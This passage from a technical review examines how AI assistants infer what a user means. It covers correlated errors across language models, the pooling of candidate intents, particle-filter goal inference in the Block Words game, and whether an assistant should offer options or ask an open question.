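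On 17 BIRD questions, all four models returned the interpretation that differs from the reference. One question asks for the tallest superhero, and two superheroes tie. The reference returns one of them, while the models returned both. Another asks how many patients with a certain laboratory result are male. The reference counts 1,924 laboratory records, while the models counted 45 patients.

Such agreement is far more common than chance would predict. On the 79 rescored BIRD questions described earlier, the models gave the non-reference interpretation in 99 of 316 answers, or 31%. If each answer independently had a 31% chance of giving that interpretation, all four models would give it on about one question.

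Most people who ask about patients probably want a count of patients. The models may therefore agree on some of the 17 questions because they correctly identify the usual meaning, rather than because they share a blind spot. The agreement becomes a problem when a user wants the number of records, because pooling the four answers would still leave that interpretation out.

### Agreement on wrong answers

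The largest studies of agreement between models use multiple-choice questions, where a program can compare millions of answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They analysed 71 models on 14,042 questions from the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from Hugging Face's leaderboard.

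| Dataset | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on their errors more often than chance would predict in 97.5% of the pairs on Helm and in every pair on Hugging Face. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after controlling for shared developers and, on Hugging Face, shared architectures. A designer who pools two of the best available models may therefore get less variety than they would expect from different brands.

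However, these percentages can't serve as $\rho$ in the joint-miss formula. Coverage depends on how often both models omit the true intent, regardless of which wrong intents they list. Two models could choose the same wrong answer whenever both fail, but still fail on mostly different questions.

Error consistency, an older measure, is closer to what a designer needs. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

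$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.91, $k$ is 0.5. When two models have the same accuracy, $k$ equals the $\rho$ in the joint-miss formula. This is because the excess agreement is $2\rho m(1-m)$ and its maximum is $2m(1-m)$.

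Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models give to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On both of their question sets, mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models.

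The chance corrections in both papers assume that unrelated models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. But some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than the corrections assume. For each pair of models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question match. This is a fairer test of whether the pair is unusually similar, but it can't detect errors that all the models share, because it 

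treats that agreement as chance.

Fermi estimates show how quickly additional models can lose their value. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, draws from different models had an error correlation of 0.591. If $N$ models have an average correlation of $r$, averaging their estimates is worth as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

independent ones. Thirty models are therefore worth 1.65 independent models, and no number of models could be worth more than 1.69. The correlation varied across the four datasets, from 0.368 to 0.601.

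That limit applies to averages. A pooled list contains the true intent if even one model proposes it, so 30 models could still improve coverage considerably.

### Rivers, weavers and open-ended prompts

Unlike a model taking a multiple-choice test, a proposer has to generate the options itself. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and compared the responses' embeddings. In 79% of cases, responses from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

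These figures need a suitable comparison. Random pairs of responses to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they were about different topics. In their revised text, Jiang and colleagues describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as calling time a river and calling it a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

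Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The models therefore seem to repeat ideas to some extent, but a high similarity score often reflects only a shared topic and style. An experimenter who used similarity scores to measure correlated misses could mistake two different intents for one.

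In one example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two visible groups, centred on rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons were rare, including 23 that each appeared in fewer than seven responses.

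Most of the rare comparisons came from responses that offered several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in those responses. Of the 617 responses with a single metaphor, 85% used a river. This fits the evidence from ambiguous questions, where lists include alternatives that separate answers leave out.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested five wordings that, for example, asked the model to avoid clichés or the metaphor most models would choose. Across twelve topics, the strongest rewordings lowered the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify more of the responses. Rewording one model's prompt can therefore change which ideas dominate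 without clearly adding many new ones.

### Training data and typical text

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, but it's hard to confirm because most companies don't publish their data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use the same sources or train on text from other models, but they leave the question open. Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression supports a role for shared components. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared architecture was associated with 7.6 points more agreement on errors, and a shared developer with 6.6 points more. But the regression can't show whether the more accurate models agree because they trained on the same text or because they learned the same regularities from different text.

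*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced recurring stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. Other models trained on the same stories would probably repeat the pattern. But models also differ in what they repeat (Google's Gemma, for example, tends to use the name Elara), so a second model can propose different candidates even if its own output is very repetitive.

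Preference tuning, which trains a model on human preferences, may also narrow the candidates. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports Liu's finding that an earlier stage of training on example answers preserved variety and that preference tuning reduced it. After preference tuning, the answers to 40–79% of questions in the TruthfulQA test all had the same meaning. But these are factual questions, and repeating one answer is desirable if it is correct.

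*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety during training on example answers, and others during preference tuning. It also argues that collecting more preferences won't correct for raters' taste for typical text, because a reward that predicts their choices perfectly will reproduce that taste.

Two models that have never seen the same data can still miss the same intents if both favour typical text. Suppose model A gives three intents probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and model B gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If each model draws ten candidates, there is a 4% chance that both miss the third intent. Now suppose each model is independently tuned in a way that squares its probabilities and rescales them, which is the earlier formula for typicality with $\gamma = 2$. This moves both models towards the obvious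 intent. The third intent's probability falls to 0.022 in model A and 0.105 in model B, and the chance that both miss it rises to 26%.

The size of this effect for real requests is unknown. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as their accuracy rises, and that this trend is stronger among instruction-tuned models, which fits the idea that tuning contributes. An experimenter could isolate the effect of tuning by measuring how often two models both miss an intent, before and after the same tuning.

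### Cases that are hard for everyone

Some requests give little indication of what the person wants. If someone types "clean up this folder" and wants its sharing permissions fixed, a human colleague would probably miss that too. Such requests create correlated misses even between proposers that have nothing in common.

Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 when the paper excluded questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data. The paper contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. Some of the correlation between models comes from the events themselves, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong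 in the same direction. Measuring how much would require human forecasts on the same 568 questions.

Faulty answer keys have a similar effect, since every model that gives a valid answer appears to fail. In the Fermi experiment, an audit found possible errors in the key for 5.5% of the questions. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty keys weren't the main reason for the correlation there. They matter much more on the 17 BIRD questions, where the models' shared answer is valid but the benchmark marks it wrong.

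Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is evidence against difficulty as the explanation for their trend on exam questions. But a question can be hard to answer while its intent is easy to guess, or the reverse. In SpecBridge, for example, most misses were failures to report rather than failures to compute.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* provides the best available control for difficulty because it compares models with matched samples of people. People also covered unusual responses less often than common ones, so part of the models' shortfall comes from some responses being hard for everyone to anticipate. But the models fell further behind people on unusual responses than they did overall, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern in those tasks.

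The same comparison is missing for the time metaphors. People have long and commonly described time as a river, so the models may use the metaphor about as often as people do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The cause of a correlation affects which remedy is likely to work, although it doesn't change the pooling formula. If people can easily name an intent that every model omits, adding people to the pool or changing the models' training could help. If people miss it too, the proposer probably needs more evidence from the user.

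### Adding other models and people

Pooling models can recover many misses despite correlated errors, as long as the system keeps every candidate instead of taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote did worse than the best single model, even though at least one model was right on nearly every question. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar gap for 17 models that answer questions about images.

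| Test | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Questions about images | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

The last column shows the coverage of a pooled list. For Colombian law, pooling reduces the misses from 9.5% to 1.6%. Some of that gain may be luck, because with 15 models and a few options per question, one of them will sometimes guess right. The misses are far from independent. If 15 models each missed half the questions independently, they would all miss a given question only about three times in 100,000.

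The scorer then has to find the right candidate in the larger pool. *Hidden Clones* used 17 models, five of them from one family, and found questions where the best model was usually right but related models outvoted it with a shared error. A system that gives an intent more weight because several models proposed it could make the same mistake. Closely related models should probably count as fewer votes, and an intent that only one model proposes should stay on the list until the scorer has compared it with the evidence.

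Models fail on more of the same questions when the questions are harder. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), five models with built-in web search tried 423 questions that required searching for text and images. All five failed on 244 of them (58%). But 49 of the other 179 were each answered correctly by only one model, so removing a model could lose answers that no other model would supply.

The gains are smaller when the aim is to cover the range of things people write. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, each additional model covered fewer new human responses than the last. The combined pool contained more responses than the human comparison sample but still covered less. Of these results, this is probably the closest to recall over intents, because it compares the models with many people's responses instead of one correct answer.

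*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found more encouraging results for product ideas. The study compared ideas from GPT-4 and from people for new products for college students that would sell for under $50. The model's ideas were better on average, judged by customers' willingness to buy, but more similar to each other. Pooling ideas from different companies' models increased diversity. Going from 100 to 1,000 model-generated ideas also steadily improved coverage, almost to the human level, but some kinds of ideas that people had proposed remained hard for the models to generate.

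Having people identify unmet needs and a language model propose products to meet them was particularly effective at increasing diversity. Terwiesch and colleagues define an idea as a match between a need and a solution, and a need is much closer to an intent than a product is. Their result therefore suggests that people should help propose the intents, even if a model does the rest. However, it concerns the variety of ideas and doesn't show how often the list included a particular user's need.

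As with the weaker model in the earlier calculation, a person who misses half of all intents could add more than a second strong model, provided they don't miss the same intents as the first model. Asking a person to suggest intents for every request would be slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to ask a varied group of people once what they might want from an assistant that manages folders, then use their answers to prompt the proposer. If one of them mentions sharing permissions, the proposer can consider that kind of intent for every later user.

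## Proposing new intents as evidence arrives

A designer can run the same proposer again after the user says or does something new, instead of adding more proposers. Unlike drawing more samples from the original prompt, this adds the new evidence to the prompt, which changes how likely the model is to propose every intent.

In the folder example, suppose the backup intent has a proposal probability of 0.01 when the prompt contains only "clean up this folder", and 0.6 once it also mentions the backup drive. Five draws from the first prompt have a 5% chance of finding the intent, and 25 draws have a 22% chance. Five draws from the second prompt have a 99% chance. If a system makes $N_t$ independent draws at step $t$, when the intent's proposal probability is $p_t$, and keeps every candidate, the chance that it has still missed the intent after $T$ steps is

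$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-p_t)^{N_t}$$

One step with a high $p_t$ is therefore enough, provided it comes before the assistant acts.

### Particles, resampling and rejuvenation

Many systems that keep proposing intents borrow from the particle filter, a method for tracking something hidden with a limited number of guesses. Each particle is a guess with a weight, and here each guess is a candidate intent. When evidence arrives, the program updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

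After a few updates, one or two particles usually hold most of the weight. Resampling draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so particles with high weights get copied and those with low weights tend to disappear. Programs often resample when the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, falls below a threshold. Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9. If four new particles are drawn from these, each particle with a weight of 0.1 has a 66% chance of disappearing. Resampling can't add an intent, and it can remove the true one if early evidence made it look unlikely.

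Rejuvenation changes some particles to restore variety. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses it to infer goals, such as which gem a character in a maze wants. The program sometimes proposes swapping a particle's goal for one that looks close to the character's current position, then accepts the swap with a probability based partly on how well each goal explains the observations. This can bring back a goal that resampling removed. But the replacements come from a fixed set, so this kind of rejuvenation can't find a goal that the designer left out.

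### Guessing a word from a tower of blocks

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* shows how a program can propose goals from outside its current list. In the paper's game, Block Words, an observer guesses the word that a player is stacking out of lettered blocks. After every move, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model proposes $N$ new words by completing a partial word on the table. It starts with the tower the player has just added to. If those letters don't look like part of a word, it checks whether the player moved a block to reach one underneath. If not, it picks a tower at random, favouring those that look most like words.

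The model then checks each new word by inverse planning, which means working out how someone with that goal would probably have moved and comparing this with the actual moves. If $Q(a)$ is the estimated length of the shortest route to the word that starts with move $a$, the probability of that move is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q(a')}}$$

A higher $\beta$ describes a more efficient player. At the fitted value of 1, a move that makes the route two steps longer is 14% as likely as the best move.

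A new word's weight is its prior probability times the probability of all the moves so far, divided by the probability of proposing it. The model multiplies the weights of words from earlier steps by the probability of the latest move. It then resamples down to $N$ particles and merges identical words.

For example, when a player puts "i" on top of "nk", the model may propose "pink". If the player then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the "p". Inverse planning therefore lowers the weight of "pink", and resampling probably removes it.

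The proposals come from letter statistics rather than a large language model, so the experiment tests repeated proposal and filtering but not how well a language model would generate the proposals.

### What people and the model guessed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 100 people each watch eight of 16 scenarios. At several points in each scenario, participants typed as many guesses as they liked and could remove old ones. The researchers divided each person's probability equally among that person's current guesses, then compared the average with the model's probabilities. They measured overlap using intersection over union, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities share nothing and 1 when they are identical.

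The best version of the model, which proposed two words per step, had an overlap of 0.35 with people, compared with 0.44 between two halves of the human group. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and proposals without inverse planning scored 0.30 to 0.32. The model was only slightly closer to people than these alternatives, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had chosen its settings to maximise this score.

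The next table shows the average probability each method gave to the true word, using the faster of two planning settings. The spread is the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | Words proposed per step | Probability of true word | Spread | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | All 145–807 | 0.153 | 0 | 7.31 |
| Proposals with inverse planning | 2 | 0.177 | 0.218 | 0.08 |
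| Proposals with inverse planning | 10 | 0.178 | 0.095 | 0.26 |
| Proposals with inverse planning | 50 | 0.178 | 0.049 | 0.95 |
| Proposals alone | 50 | 0.146 | 0.035 | 0.003 |

Proposing 50 words instead of two left the average almost unchanged but made individual runs much more consistent. With two words, some runs gave the true word a high probability and others missed it, so the average is a poor measure of how often the true word was missing. Consistency matters because an assistant runs once for each user.

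Exact inference includes every word, but it gave the true word a slightly lower probability than inference over the proposed words did. It starts with its probability spread across hundreds of words, whereas the proposals favour words that continue a visible tower, which was probably a good guide in most scenarios.

A comparison of proposers supports using the latest evidence. One version of the model completed any tower on the table, and another started with the tower from the last move. With two proposals per step, the first gave the true word a probability of 0.115 and the second 0.163. The first took five proposals to reach 0.162 and did no better with 50. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports both 0.153 and 0.177 for what appears to be one configuration of the main model.

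New evidence can also mislead a proposer. In scenarios that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call garden paths, the first moves seem to spell one word but only prepare for another. In one scenario, people and the two-word model both still favored "atom" and "custom" after the moves had begun to suggest other words. With more proposals, the model mostly avoided this by considering new words at every step. People kept their early guesses longer, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take as a sign that they don't look for new hypotheses after every observation.

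The scenario for "chump" comes closest to a blind spot. The moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely, and neither most people nor the model with two proposals thought of "chump" until the twelfth and last step. Exact inference gave it a substantial probability by step ten, even though its prior was low. Repeated proposal found the word only when the player had almost finished spelling it, which leaves an assistant little time to help.

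### How thought-tracing revises its hypotheses

Thought-tracing uses a language model to propose four hypotheses about a character's mental state in the first step and to update them in each later step. The model updates each hypothesis separately, given that hypothesis and the story so far. The scorer then weighs the four updated hypotheses as in the first step, and the program resamples if the effective sample size is below 2.

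The model can add an intent missing from the first list at this stage, because it may rewrite a hypothesis completely. But each new hypothesis starts from an old one in the prompt, which may well keep the model close to its first idea. The Block Words model, by contrast, proposes words without looking at its earlier guesses.

Resampling also reduces the variety of hypotheses in thought-tracing. Kim and colleagues use greedy decoding, so two copies of one hypothesis should produce the same update. When the hypotheses share too many words, the program rejuvenates them by paraphrasing. This changes the wording without adding an intent, and a good matching rule would merge the hypotheses again.

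Kim and colleagues used four hypotheses throughout and didn't test other numbers, nor did they test the method without rejuvenation. They did test three other changes with three models on three benchmarks:

| Change | Effect on score, in points | Worse in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out what the character perceived | −20.8 to 0 | 8 of 9 tests |
| Give all hypotheses equal weight | −9.0 to 0 | 8 of 9 tests |
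| Have the model correct its last hypothesis before writing the next | −9.0 to +0.2 | 8 of 9 tests |

The last change comes closest to testing regeneration, and it mostly hurt results. The first change suggests that better evidence in the prompt can matter more than careful weighting. But the scorer also uses the perceptions, so the loss doesn't come only from worse proposals.

The method's errors also show that new evidence can make proposals worse. When a character searching a house kept coming across an object without picking it up, the models often proposed that the character was looking for that object. A person would conclude that the character was not looking for it. Each sighting adds another mention of the object to the prompt, which probably makes the models more likely to propose the wrong hypothesis.

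### Poor fit as a trigger

Proposing new intents at every step takes computing time, so a designer may prefer to do it only when the current candidates explain the evidence badly. The effective sample size can't be used to detect this, because it is highest when the rescaled weights are equal, even if every candidate fits badly. The test for when to propose has to use how well the candidates fit before their weights are rescaled.

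*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) does this for hypotheses about the hidden state of an environment rather than intents. Its program draws new hypotheses when the total weight before rescaling falls below a threshold. It then replays all the recorded actions under each new hypothesis and favours those that fit the whole history. In the folder example, the equivalent total is the denominator of Bayes' rule. It was 0.015 after the user connected the drive, so a threshold of 0.05 would have triggered a new proposal.

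New intents need to be checked against the whole history because a proposer that has just read about a backup drive will naturally suggest intents that explain the drive. The designer also has to avoid counting the drive twice. Suppose the backup intent makes up 60% of the new draws, deletion 30% and sorting 10%. Those shares already reflect the drive, so using them as priors and multiplying by the drive's likelihoods counts it again. The backup intent then gets a posterior of 97%, compared with 87% under the priors used earlier.

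Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, apply a poor-fit test to people's goals. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and a language model repeatedly proposes goals such as opening the oven. The program works out how the arm should move for each goal and compares that direction with the person's input. If the input points away from the movement for every goal, the robot stops helping, and the next prompt includes the fact that none of the goals fitted.

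This trigger can easily fail to fire when the person's goal is missing from the list. A wrong goal passes the test if its direction is within 90 degrees of the person's input, which happens half the time for a random direction. If five wrong goals point in independent random directions, all five fail the test on only one input in 32, on average. Longer lists make the trigger fire less often, because one goal in roughly the right direction is enough to prevent it. Continued steering gives the trigger more chances to fire, though, and the model keeps proposing new goals whether or not it does.

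The rule for ending each round of proposals is also weak. The program goes through the model's suggestions one at a time and stops when the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is 5% or less. If the first two suggestions are the same, no goal has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. For a model that suggests three goals with probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, the first two suggestions match 49% of the time. Unless the program also requires a minimum number of suggestions, which the paper doesn't mention, it would often stop with a single goal.

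Twelve people tried the system, and eleven preferred it to direct control and two other assistants. Participants finished tasks about as quickly as with direct control but spent less time steering. Fu and colleagues compared complete systems that differ in many ways, so the study doesn't show how much the poor-fit test contributed. Running the same system with and without the test's result in the prompt would isolate its effect.

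*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) describes a system with different triggers. It keeps a list of needs that a person seeking support may have, and refreshes the list when it has too few needs, when uncertainty between them stays high, or when a newly proposed need explains the conversation better than the best existing one. The third trigger is the most useful for finding a missing intent because it can work even when an existing candidate fits fairly well. But the system has to propose the new need before it can make the comparison, so this is closer to proposing needs regularly than to waiting for a sign that one is missing.

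### When a wrong intent fits the evidence

No test of fit helps if the early evidence suits a wrong candidate. Suppose a user who wants old files moved to the backup drive sorts the folder by date before connecting the drive. That is normal behaviour for this intent, but it fits the listed intents just as well. Someone who wants to delete temporary files might sort by date with probability 0.3, and someone who wants subfolders with probability 0.4. With equal priors, the denominator is 0.35, far above the threshold of 0.05, so the program doesn't look for new intents. If the assistant deletes files at this point, the user will connect the drive too late to prevent the mistake.

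A model that proposes new intents after every step doesn't need an alarm for missing intents, but it still has to think of the right one from ambiguous evidence. "Chump" was missing from the hypothesis set for most of its scenario, even though the model proposed new words after every move. So before an action that the user can't undo, the model shouldn't skip asking just because a proposed intent fits the evidence well.

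### Options, open questions and corrections

A multiple-choice question built from the candidate set has the same gaps as the set. "Should I delete the temporary files or sort everything into subfolders?" leaves out the backup, while "What would you like done with these files?" lets the user ask for it. A "none of these" option can show that an intent is missing, but not which one.

The better question depends on how often the list misses and how well the system understands free text. Let $m$ be the chance that the user's intent is missing from the options, and $q$ the chance that the system correctly identifies the intent from an open reply. If people always choose correctly, a multiple-choice question succeeds with probability $1-m$ and an open one with probability $q$. Offering the options with "none of these", and following that answer with an open question, succeeds with probability

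$$1 - m + mq$$

and takes $1+m$ questions on average. With $m = 0.3$ and $q = 0.8$, the three approaches succeed 70%, 80% and 94% of the time. However, people may settle for an option that is only close. If half of those whose intent is missing do so, the combined approach drops to 82%, barely better than asking an open question straight away.

REVOIR, the assistant that weighs the value of asking against acting, asks questions that fall between the two kinds. Its language model writes them from a summary of the current candidates, so they tend to ask about differences between listed intents. But the user replies in free text, and the model then uses the whole conversation to propose a new list of up to five intents, keeping or dropping old ones. In the question-answering test, it also scores every intent from scratch, so adding an intent late doesn't lower its score. A reply such as "neither,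 I'm moving them to the drive" would almost certainly put the backup on the next list, though a bare "that's not relevant" would not help much.

Users can also correct the assistant after it acts. In one test with a small Llama model, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that REVOIR scored up to 0.57 out of 1 for correctness when users could reject an answer and explain what they meant, with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. When the first answer ended the conversation, its best score was 0.55, with 5.6 questions. Corrections can therefore replace some questions, at least when a wrong answer does no harm. The scores don't measure how often a correction added a missing intent. A language model that knew the true intent simulated the users, and human annotators agreed with its decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

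An open-ended reply can lose its advantage if the system forces it into fixed categories. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt that turns comments on film recommendations into preferences, but only for type, year and genre. If a viewer asks for something under 90 minutes, the output format can't represent that intent.

Corrections can be ambiguous too. In that paper's film task, "The recommendations are not comedies" means that the user wants comedies, and the prompt has to include this convention. In ordinary conversation, "not comedies" could just as easily be a request to stop suggesting them. A system should therefore propose several interpretations of a correction, as it would for the original request.
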